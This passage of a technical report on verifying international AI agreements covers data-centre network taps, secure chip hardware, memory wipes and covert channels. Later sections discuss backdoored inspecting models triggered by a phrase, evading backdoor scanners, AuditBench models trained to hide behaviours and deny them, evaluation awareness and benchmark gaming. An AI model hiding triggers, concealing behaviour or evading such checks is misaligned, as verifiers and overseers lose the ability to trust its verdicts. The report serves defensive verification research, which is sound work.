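The chip is vulnerable because the host owns it and can attack it in private. If the host extracts the secret key, it can sign any statement it likes. Both parties also have to trust the manufacturer. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* objects that this hardware belongs to a handful of companies, and that international verification can't depend on any single firm's supply chain. Cankaya doubts that rivals would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. A joint design with a fully open supply chain would answer part of this objection, but it wouldn't help with chips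 already installed in data centres.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that minimal versions of attestation would soon be available for testing models in private, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed open, thoroughly vetted designs for the chips' security features as an unsolved problem. Manufacturers would then have to adopt those designs. Attestation is therefore the closest of the proposals to ordinary commercial use, though it is probably further than most from use between rivals.

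### Secure processors in tamper-proof enclosures

A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, moves the monitoring into a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, this processor could save copies of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. An enclosure around the processor and the AI chip could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

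Unlike attestation, this approach lets engineers design the processor for security alone and add it to chips already in use. The processor is also much closer to the computation than a tap on an outside cable, so it could reveal hidden calculations whose results never leave the building. But Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip, and they list tamper-proof enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop.

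FlexHEG also requires both parties to trust the same processor, a problem that Cankaya tries to avoid. The host can't open an installed unit to look for leaks without setting off the enclosure and losing an expensive chip, so it would have to examine a random sample before installation, as the host in the Y-12 demonstration could have done with its foreign seals. The host might also object to a device that can cut its chips off from one another, since a rival could use this to disable a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a mechanism can enforce rules as well as check them, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

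Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Their estimate doesn't establish that anyone has done this work.

### A jointly verified data centre

Another option is to build one facility that both parties have verified and to bring secret evidence there for checking. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose combining such a facility with narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They think states could, with a serious effort, verify compliance with rules on data centres this way within a few years.

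If the complicated analysis happened in a shared facility, the parties could concentrate their guards and inspections on one building and use fairly simple monitoring devices elsewhere. But the host's models and customer data would have to leave its premises, and the facility would need computers that neither side could have rigged. Scher and Thiergart call such trusted infrastructure "a tall order" and say work on it must start early.

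The evaluation environment in Cankaya's design does the same job, but each party brings its own computers, and he would prefer to put an environment in every monitored data centre so that no secrets have to leave the site. He concedes that each extra environment is another place where information could leak. An environment might be as small as three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a data centre, but a country with fifty monitored sites would have to guard fifty of them. If the parties disagreed only about where to put the environments, they could still write the same tests for the computers inside.

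### Who would supply and check each device

Some of the proposals do not specify who would supply the equipment, and most do not use the terms "certification" and "authentication". Applying those terms to each device shows where the two sides' work would differ.

| Device | Who supplies it | What the host must certify | What the inspector must authenticate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic limiter | Open; Lucid Computing proposes joint design for the routers that work with it | It does not copy the contents of the traffic | It enforces the agreed limit on every cable |
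| Network tap | Inspector | It sends out only correct hashes | It receives all the traffic, and nobody has replaced it |
| Re-timing device on the tap's output | Host | It removes hidden signals in timing and light | It passes on every hash unchanged |
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Either, with joint inspection | Nothing reaches the inspector by another path | Its copy is complete, and the part contains no electronics |
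| Radio and sound sensors | Inspector | They can send only an alarm | They detect signals at the agreed strength |
| Evaluation clusters | Host, inspector and third party, one each | Only the agreed verdict leaves | Its own cluster receives the real data and reports truthfully |
| AI chip with attestation | Chip manufacturer | The signed statements reveal only agreed facts | The chip reports truthfully, and its key is still secret |
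| FlexHEG-style processor | Open; both parties must vet it | It cannot leak the chip's memory or disable the chip without permission | It is attached to the working chip, and nobody has opened the enclosure |
| Jointly verified data centre | Both parties together | The secrets it sends there stay there | The facility runs the agreed checks on genuine evidence |

The host can do much of its certification of the tap by continuously comparing hashes, even after installation. With an attested chip or a FlexHEG-style processor, both parties depend mainly on what they learned about the hardware beforehand, as was the case with the instruments for Mayak.

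### Work since July 2026

Researchers seem to be moving towards devices outside the AI chips. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that experts had mostly agreed on a minimum product. In this design, devices added to a data centre would collect evidence and a verification cluster with tightly limited output would check it, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

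In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, with a supplement on verification. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Cankaya and colleagues had earlier expected that a small team could build a demonstration version of their tap in a few months. The estimates are compatible, since a demonstration device would need much more work before it could withstand attacks by a rival's intelligence service.

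By August, Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, England, had prototyped network taps and was building a pilot system for verifying inference. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, its head, Tom Milton, wrote that the field had about 15 full-time engineers worldwide and that total spending on it so far was less than £15 million. Milton was asking the British government to support such work, so he had an interest in showing how little had been done. According to a second-hand account in *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, Amodo's own progress report listed most of 17 areas of engineering work as either not started or not on track, though the account's figures add up to 18.

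Cankaya is similarly cautious. At his request, *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified explanation of his design, emphasises that it is a proposal and that many of its parts still need extensive work. He has also listed unanswered questions about the tap, such as how much traffic each hash should cover, how to install the tap securely and how to power it. The two parties would have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers, because the host can't check the inspector's hashes unless both divide the traffic in the same way.

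## Draft acceptance criteria for a data-centre network tap

The parties would have to write down many details before either could test a tap, including how much traffic each hash covers. The short protection profile below illustrates what such a document might contain and where it would have blanks. A protection profile sets requirements for a type of device without naming a product. No government or laboratory has proposed this one, although its main requirements follow those that Cankaya lists in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

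### An illustrative profile

As in Cankaya's design, the inspector supplies the tap and the host supplies the re-timing device that passes the hashes on. The profile assumes that guards control access to the building, that the host keeps a copy of all the traffic, and that both sides use the same hash function. The main threats it addresses are that the host might route data around the tap or replace the tap, and that the inspector might have built the tap to hide the host's secrets in its output.

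| Criterion | Requirement | Test | Pass mark | Protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hashes | Each group of packets produces one hash, computed by the agreed function | Both parties send traffic through the tap at full speed and compute the hashes separately | No mismatch in an agreed number of trials | Both |
| No bypass | No data crosses the boundary without passing through the tap | Inspectors trace every cable, send marked packets by every route, and try to signal by radio, sound and power line | Every marked packet appears in the hashes, and other leaks stay below an agreed number of bits per second | Inspector |
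| No other output | The inspector receives hashes and nothing else | The host compares every hash with its own calculation before releasing it | No extra or altered bits, and no more faults than the agreed limit | Host |
| No timing or optical side channel | Hashes and packets leave on a fixed schedule, in light that the re-timing equipment generates afresh | Testers make the sender vary its timing, brightness and wavelength, then look for the variation at the far end | The receiver recovers less than an agreed number of bits per second | Host on the hash link, inspector on the traffic link |
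| Match with the agreed design | The installed tap contains the agreed circuit and no other functions | Laboratories dismantle randomly selected copies and read their configuration with separate equipment | Identical configuration, and no unexplained part in an agreed number of teardowns | Both |

The last criterion matters less to the host than it did for warhead instruments, because the host can check the tap's output while the tap is in use. The inspector has no such check if someone replaces the tap. The teardowns would be more useful if the tap were simple. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the logic could be simple enough to inspect physically if the tap only collected evidence and left the compliance checks to other machines.

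The tap would probably use an FPGA. Cankaya and colleagues see this as some protection against trojans, since a chip maker cannot know in advance what circuit the chip will hold. They note exceptions. For example, the chip's inputs and outputs have fixed positions, so a trojan there could affect the data whatever circuit the engineers later installed.

### Speed and the size of a hash group

A tap will miss packets if it can't keep up with the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 AI chips at full load would send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second. They deliberately assume a wasteful case, in which each token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead. One circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function, processes about 34 gigabits a second, so twelve copies could handle about 410 gigabits a second. They would fill about 13 per cent of an FPGA that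 costs around $4,000.

Those figures describe what the chip should be able to do. The team's simulation, written in Python, ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for that cluster. The evidence for some of the parts is better. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden, and Cankaya and colleagues report that such wardens have handled 100 gigabits a second. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp its traffic, according to Cankaya. But the exchange trusts its own devices, and no rival state is trying to get secrets out through them.

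The number of packets in each hash affects how well the host's secrets are protected, as well as the speed. If a hash covered one packet containing one token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin, could try about 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month. They assume about 1,000 plausible choices for each token, so the chip could recover sequences of up to about seven tokens. They suggest sending at least ten tokens together.

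Ten tokens per hash may be too few. If the text were predictable enough to leave 100 plausible choices for each token, the same chip could try every ten-token sequence in about six days (author's calculation). The proposed alternative of one hash for every 100 packets is much safer. Even with only two choices for each token, the chip would need about 200 million years to try every sequence. In the wasteful case, the larger group also cuts the inspector's storage from 200 petabytes of hashes a year, with one hash per packet, to two petabytes. However, the host must reproduce all 100 packets exactly whenever the inspector challenges one hash.

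### How many clean trials are enough

"No mismatch in an agreed number of trials" needs a number. The calculations here are the author's own. Suppose that the parties run *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

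To show that there is less than one false alarm per million, the parties would therefore need about three million clean trials.

Cankaya expects a finished system to screen millions of workloads a day, so it could complete three million trials in about a day. A prototype would take far longer. With the zero-knowledge method that takes 803 seconds per proof, three million trials would take 100 chips about nine months.

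One false alarm per million is also a lax standard at that scale. A system that screened three million workloads a day could produce three false alarms every day. To show that it would produce fewer than one a year, the parties would need about 3.3 billion trials without a false alarm, or three years of operation at full rate. They are unlikely to wait that long, so they will probably have to start with a weaker guarantee and tighten it as the system builds a record.

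A hash is much easier to test than a verdict on a workload, but a tap produces so many hashes that errors must be much rarer. A full 100-gigabit link with 200-byte packets carries 62.5 million packets a second, or 625,000 hashes at 100 packets each. The tap would finish three million trials in about five seconds, but at one error per million hashes, the parties would have an error to resolve every 1.6 seconds. A limit of one error a year would be more useful, and testing it would require three years of error-free operation on one tap or about 11 days on 100 identical taps.

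The agreement should also fix the number of attempts. A good tap that makes one error in ten million hashes has about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in a three-million-trial test, and its supplier would reasonably ask for another try. But repeated tries also help bad taps pass. A tap that makes one error per million has only a 5 per cent chance of passing once, but a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The parties could instead allow one error in a longer test, which would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

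### What a deliberate fault can carry

This arithmetic assumes that faults happen by chance, with the same probability in the test as in use. That is a fair assumption for a loose connector or a memory error, but not for a tap whose builders gave it a hidden switch. Such a tap could run perfectly through three million trials, or any larger number, before the planned faults began, so a clean test places no limit on deliberate faults.

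Deliberate faults matter because they can carry a message. Cankaya counts one bit for each fault, which is right if the inspector learns only whether a single output failed. But the builders can also decide which outputs fail. Suppose that the parties tolerate up to five failures in 1,000 disclosures. In another calculation of the author's own, the number of possible patterns is

C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + … + C(1000, 5) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹²

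where C(1000, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* failures from 1,000 disclosures. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 43, so the choice of pattern can carry about 43 bits, not five.

| Failures tolerated in 1,000 disclosures | Bits the pattern can carry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 43 |
| 10 | 78 |

A 256-bit encryption key would fit into six such batches, with 30 failures in 6,000 disclosures. A key is tiny compared with a model, but the right one could decrypt the model.

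The problem is worse for the tap because it produces so many hashes. At one fault per million hashes, each fault can carry about 20 bits, and at 625,000 hashes a second the key would leak in about 20 seconds. Even ten faults a year could carry about 420 bits, since the builders could place them anywhere among some 20 trillion hashes. The parties therefore have to limit both the number of faults and what the inspector can learn from each one.

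Cankaya would ideally build each tap from several separate devices with different supply chains and compare their hashes. If one device failed, the host could release the hash the others agreed on, and the inspector would see no gap. Alternatively, the host could report only how many faults occurred in each hour. That would cut the message that ten faults a year could carry to about 110 bits, but the inspector would no longer know which traffic lacked a valid hash, which a host could exploit.

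These figures also assume that the host stops a wrong hash before the inspector receives it. A hash is 256 bits long and looks random, so a rigged tap could send a stolen key in place of one. If the host only checked a copy afterwards, it would discover the theft too late. The profile therefore requires the comparison before release. The delay would be short, but the host's own hashing equipment would have to be as fast and reliable as the tap.

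The fault limit depends on how often taps fail by accident and how much information the inspector could leak through deliberate faults. If the limit is below the accidental rate, the parties will keep investigating equipment that is merely broken. If it is far above that rate, the inspector can use the difference to send messages. Tests can measure the accidental rate, and the possible leak can be calculated, but the host has to decide how many bits a year it is willing to lose.

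Hosts can use failures in the same way, by interrupting answers and blaming the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this channel from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day. If each answer has up to 8,000 tokens, the point where it breaks off can carry 13 bits, which gives about a kilobit a day. If the recipient could tell the chips apart, the choice of which chip fails could add nearly 18 bits per failure, raising the total to about three kilobits a day (author's calculation). Both totals are small, but they rest on failures during training, because the team found no comparable figures for chips that serve users.

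### Timing, radio and power lines

The published figures for timing are estimates. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the device holds packets for a short window and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a 10-millisecond window on a 100-gigabit link, the host could still signal by varying the number of packets in each window from none to about 625,000, which carries about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of the packets could carry far more, because the host controls all the outgoing connections and can interleave them freely. The team would therefore fix both the number of packets per connection and their order, so that the host could signal only by opening and closing connections. They have not measured how much would still get through, and they say the whole arrangement needs empirical validation.

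Leaks that avoid the cables are harder to test for because they depend on the building. Cankaya considers a limit of 1,000 bits a second realistic, which is the closest thing to a published pass mark for the "no bypass" criterion. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of text would take less than half a minute (author's calculation). The limit would stop a host from removing a secretly trained model, but not from asking that model questions and receiving short answers.

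The quantity to measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the hidden signal compared with the background where a receiver might be. Enclosures, filters and jammers all reduce it. Cankaya gives priority to radio and power lines, the channels with the most capacity. Power filters that meet military emission standards exist, but manufacturers make few of them and do most of the assembly and testing by hand. He also favours "look-through" jamming, in which a jammer keeps listening for suspicious signals, but says it still needs a hardware demonstration. Until someone demonstrates it, the parties could agree on the limit without knowing whether any affordable equipment would meet it.

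### Messages inside the answers

A tap could pass all five criteria and still let through messages hidden in a model's answers. In the worst case, these messages could carry 40 megabits a second, which is 40,000 times the limit just discussed for leaks around the tap. The tap's usefulness therefore depends largely on how exactly the calculation is repeated.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, accept that repeated runs often give different results. Their method compares the tokens a provider sent with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model to judge whether the differences are small enough to be harmless numerical noise. According to Cankaya, it can detect whether the provider used a cheaper, less precise version of the model. The result is still statistical, so the parties would have to agree on how much difference to allow.

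The estimate of 0.1 bits of hidden information per token comes from a similar method by Roy Rinberg and others. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. If the host could choose every token freely, each could carry about 17 bits. The method reduced this to less than half a per cent, at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. This measurement is the best available basis for a pass mark, but its false-alarm rate is 100 times the one-per-million standard. If that rate applied to each screened workload, three million screenings a day would produce 300 false alarms. A more tolerant test would produce fewer, but would leave more room for hidden messages.

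Exact repetition would avoid this trade-off. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that a model already gives bit-for-bit identical results if the conditions the host would have to record stay the same. This is compatible with what Karvonen and colleagues observed, since those conditions normally vary between runs and go unrecorded. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for one of its large models that gives the same result however many requests the chips process together. Cankaya and colleagues describe the loss of speed as "supposedly minimal". An independent measurement would help, because a host will resist any rule that slows its chips.

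The inspector may want to repeat the computation on a different type of chip from the host's. The Verde project got identical results on several types of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of additions and using higher-precision numbers. Cankaya instead wrote software that imitates the host chip's rounding on another processor, and demonstrated it on a model with four billion parameters. He calls it a proof of concept and did not optimise it for speed. Frontier models are far larger, and it is unclear how much slower the imitation would be for them.

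If exact repetition works at scale, the pass mark is that no bit may differ. Otherwise, the parties need a limit on unexplained information, which is the approach of *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*. An agreement could express this limit in bits per token and lower it as the methods improve.

### A pass mark that depends on the host's speed

Engineers have also tested memory wipes on real machines. These wipes are the suggested check for hidden work that stays inside the building. In the tests described in Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the inspector sends a short random seed, and the machine uses it to fill its memory with a long series of hashes, each of which depends on earlier ones. A host that had kept something else in memory would have to recompute the missing hashes when the inspector asked for them, which should take longer than the inspector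 allows.

The pass mark is that recomputing a value must take more hashes than the host can compute in the time allowed. Amodo Design measured 40.9 million hashes a second on a server with a 32-core AMD processor and allowed one millisecond, so a cheating host could compute 40,900. The engineers therefore arranged the values so that recomputing one would take at least 65,536 hashes, or 1.6 times what the host could compute. A host with secret equipment more than 1.6 times as fast would defeat the test, so the parties would have to agree on how fast the host's hardware could be, and update the figure as chips improve.

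Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory along with an attached drive. It then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and used them to estimate that wiping the memory in one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, but it has not tried this. Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. The 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could therefore take more than 24 hours, and few hosts would accept that much downtime for every check.

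Some memory will always remain unwiped, because the machine needs it to run the test. Amodo Design thinks it can reduce this to less than one gibibyte, but that is enough to hold a small language model of about two billion parameters at four bits each (author's calculation). The company also had to correct its first published results, which misstated the wipe time because they left out part of the security requirement. The parties should therefore have someone else check the calculation behind a pass mark before they agree to it.

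### What could be written now

The requirements for the tap are mostly ready, and so are the tests that compare one string of bits with another. The values still missing are limits that depend on physical signals, rare faults or the skill of an examiner.

| Subject | Could be written now | Measurement still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct hashes | Hash function, at least 100 packets per hash, number of trials and attempts | Error rate of a real tap at 100 gigabits a second or more |
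| No bypass | Cable inspection and marked packets | Leakage by radio, sound and power line from a working data centre with the defences installed |
| No other output | Bit-by-bit comparison before release, and the formula for fault leakage | Accidental fault rate, which sets the lowest workable limit |
| Timing and optical channels | Fixed schedule, fixed packet order and fresh light | Bits per second that a skilled attacker can still send |
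| Match with the design | Bit-by-bit comparison of the configuration, and random selection | Share of deliberate alterations that a laboratory finds in blind tests |
| Repeating the model's work | The records that the host must keep | Exactness and cost of repeats for the largest models |
| Memory wipes | The rule that recomputing must take longer than the time allowed | Wipe time on a full rack, and the fastest hashing a host could achieve |

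Baker and colleagues say that taps and methods for analysing what they record still need research, and recommend pilot programmes and contests in which outsiders attack the designs. A pilot could start with the setup Cankaya and colleagues suggest, which has one server running a model, a tap built on an FPGA and a second server to check the results. That would be enough to measure error rates, timing leaks and how exactly repeated runs match on a modest model. Measuring leaks around the tap would require a real building with its own power supply, and a host willing to let outsiders try to get data out of it.

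## Why an AI model is harder to admit by test

A network tap can show that the record of a conversation is genuine, and repeating the calculation can show which model was used. Neither can show whether the user was planning a fraud. Cankaya considers the banned use of an approved model the hardest kind of violation to detect. Someone has to read the conversation and judge it, but human inspectors could not keep up with millions of records a day, and the host would not want to show them its customers' messages. An AI model could read the conversations inside the evaluation environment and release only a verdict. The parties would then have to accept the model as they would any other instrument.

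### A model as the trusted third party

Two parties who want an answer based on secrets they won't show each other can ask a third party they both trust, or use cryptography. Cryptographic methods need the question to be written as a precise calculation. They work well for finding which of two numbers is larger, but "Did this conversation help someone commit fraud?" is not a precise calculation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable AI model as the third party. The two parties agree beforehand on the model, its instructions (the prompt), the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may give. The model keeps nothing from one use to the next.

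In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores personal data insecurely, while the company wants to keep its software secret. The two agree on a model and the exact wording of the question. The model examines the code and the database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO". An AI agreement could use the same arrangement, except that the model would examine conversations instead of code, and the prompt would include a list of banned uses.

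This would be an information barrier with an AI model as its processor. The model could apply rules written in ordinary language, and negotiators could change a rule by rewriting the prompt instead of building a new instrument. Running the model this way would also be much faster than running it under cryptographic protection, which takes hundreds of seconds per token, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026).

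Duddu and He built what they call the first working version of the idea, running models with 7 to 9 billion parameters inside protected areas of Intel and Nvidia chips. Their system signs a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a hash of each secret input. Another signature links both to the prompt and the output, so a verifier can confirm which model examined which evidence under which instructions. A model from a different company checks every output for secrets, and the system pads answers to a fixed length to prevent a timing leak. However, everyone has to trust the chip makers, and the design does not address side-channel attacks on the chips. Two rival governments would probably reject it for those reasons.

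Better hardware would not remove the other weakness. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees depend on assumptions about how the model behaves, rather than on mathematics as cryptographic guarantees do. They also assume that someone has already vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors, but that vetting is most of the problem for two rivals.

### Triggers hidden in a model

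A backdoor, the AI version of a hidden switch, makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. A host that supplied the inspecting model could train it to answer "no violation" whenever a conversation contained a certain phrase, then add the phrase to the conversations it wanted to hide.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that testers can't always find such backdoors. Their proofs are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, just as an inspecting model sorts conversations into permitted and banned. The paper makes separate claims about testers who can only query the model and those who can also see inside it.

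The claim that a backdoor can be undetectable covers any classifier when testers can only submit inputs and look at outputs, and it assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A malicious trainer can alter the model so that, in effect, it checks each input for a valid signature. Whoever has the secret key can then change any input slightly and get the answer they want. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Three million clean trials would be no evidence against such a backdoor.

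The claim about testers who can see inside the model is stronger but covers far fewer models. Even with all the weights and the training data, these testers have no efficient way to tell the altered model from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for models built on random Fourier features, a fairly simple technique, and for random networks with one hidden layer. The trainer uses the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems are hard to solve, "continuous learning with errors" for the Fourier models and "sparse principal component analysis" for the networks.

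Parties to an agreement would probably both have the inspecting model's weights, so the claim about questioning alone would not settle whether they could detect a backdoor. The stronger claim does not extend directly to large language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which trained weights don't follow. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to some deeper networks, but only if the first layer stays random and untrained. A proof for language models exists, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that is still far too inefficient for practical use. In practice, an examiner with the weights may well find a backdoor in a language model, but can't prove there isn't one.

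The stronger construction tampers only with random numbers, so the parties could block it by generating those numbers jointly, much as Cankaya and colleagues combine two generators in their tap. The trainer would also have to prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, and that proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. Training the model a little more after delivery may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input.

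*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Training can't install a trigger that is too hard to learn, and a defender can learn to recognise any trigger it does install from the same number of labelled examples. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a party testing an instrument before use would not have. The result also doesn't cover trainers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, and a hostile government that supplied the model could do either.

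### What examiners have found

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches a model's weights for likely triggers. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to repeat parts of the examples that planted the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as one in five (author's calculation, at 95 per cent confidence).

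Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss other types of backdoor. It may also work less well on an inspecting model with only two possible answers. Such a model would answer "no violation" to most honest records, so the same answer to a trigger might not look unusual.

Scanners can also fail against an attacker who knows how they work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that finds a word from the trigger phrase without running the model. An attacker who knew which weights the method reads could reduce its success to 0 out of 16 without making the backdoor less effective. If an agreement named one scanner as its test, the supplier would know what to evade. As with detectors, each side would want to keep some of its checks private.

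Even a successful search for a backdoor may not produce proof. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports finding phrases close to the trigger of one backdoored model, but none of them activated the backdoor. An examiner with that result would have good reason to be suspicious but could not show the other party the model giving a wrong verdict.

A rival's model might also be biased without any trigger phrase. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary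 conversation and 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. For these, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so stronger auditors would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop in other ways. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

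*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models in its experiment. The experimenters had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to relevant prompts. A government that wanted to corrupt an inspecting model would aim for a behaviour that appeared much less often.

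These success rates correspond to *d*, a laboratory's chance of finding an alteration in hardware. More teardowns can sometimes make up for a low *d*, but copies of a model are identical, so examining another copy with the same method adds very little, and a better or different method is needed.

### When a model recognises a test

Somebody has to build a hidden switch into a radiation detector, but a language model can develop something similar without anyone planning it, because it may learn to distinguish tests from real use. This is known as evaluation awareness, and in September 2025 researchers reported that it had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run at OpenAI. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

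An inspecting model should be less likely than a chatbot to detect that it is being tested. It examines records in a fixed format, one at a time, and keeps no memory between them, so it can't work out from earlier cases that the acceptance tests are over. Testers could insert violations into genuine old records, but they would have to make the violations look natural, and the host would have to let them use realistic records. They should also vary details such as dates, since a model could use a date to tell an old test from current evidence.

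### The same model with two scores

A model's test score depends partly on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and manages what it can see of its earlier work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The foundation uses the first harness to compare models from different companies, while the second used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's view of its earlier work. If an agreement had required 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the harness, one side could have cited a genuine result to show that the model passed, and the other could have cited a genuine result to show that it failed.

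An inspecting model would need a harness too, for example to divide a long conversation into parts and decide how much of it the model sees at once. The model might easily catch a violation spread across several parts in one set-up but miss it in another. In the AuditBench experiments, the agent's success rate ranged from 22.3 to 58.0 per cent depending on which tool it had. The lowest rate came with a tool meant to make the models more honest, which often made them admit to faults they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads.

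How the parties ask for a verdict also matters. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether the points of a graph were coloured so that no two connected points had the same colour. Its answers were right only 35 per cent of the time, and it recognised just 14 per cent of the correct colourings. It succeeded more often at writing a program that did the check correctly. Newer models would probably do much better, but the example suggests giving exact questions to ordinary software that both sides can examine, and leaving the model to judge only what the software can't.

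### Published tests wear out

Parties might prefer a well-known public test, because both can examine it and neither controls it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was such a test for AI coding, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI based this on an audit, which found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

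That is at least 82 problems, or about a sixth of the whole set. A model that solved every problem could still have failed all of these, while a model that had seen the published answers could have passed by producing what the faulty checks expected. If the pass mark had been 90 per cent, an acceptance rule based on this test might therefore have rejected a model that solved the problems and admitted one that remembered the answers.

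Public tests of an inspecting model would have the same weakness, and the supplier would have a strong reason to train the model on them. Published examples of what the model flags would also help the host disguise its violations, even if it had no part in training the model.

### What each remedy solves

The parties can use a hash to prevent anyone from swapping the model or changing its set-up after testing. Before testing, they compute a hash of everything that can affect a verdict, including the weights, prompt, harness and settings, and each party checks it again before use. This works better for a model than for a detector, because changing a single bit gives a different hash. But the check doesn't detect a backdoor that was already there before testing.

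Secret tests deal with leaked answers. Each side writes its own cases and gives the other a hash of them before seeing the finished model. The supplier then provides a hash of the model, the parties run all the cases, and each side reveals its cases so the other can confirm they haven't changed. The order matters because a supplier that saw the cases early could train the model on them, and a tester that had the model early could search for records the model gets wrong and fill the test with those. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists secret test content and infrastructure that is open to inspection among its best practices.

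Secret cases can also be hard for a model to recognise as tests if they closely resemble real records. But they are unlikely to reveal a trigger, because the party that planted it will leave it out of its own cases and the other party doesn't know what it is. Neither party can check the other's cases for mistakes beforehand, and experience with SWE-bench Verified suggests that some will be faulty. The parties therefore need a procedure for removing faulty cases after both have seen them. Otherwise a party could make its own cases impossible to pass and so keep an effective veto over the model's admission.

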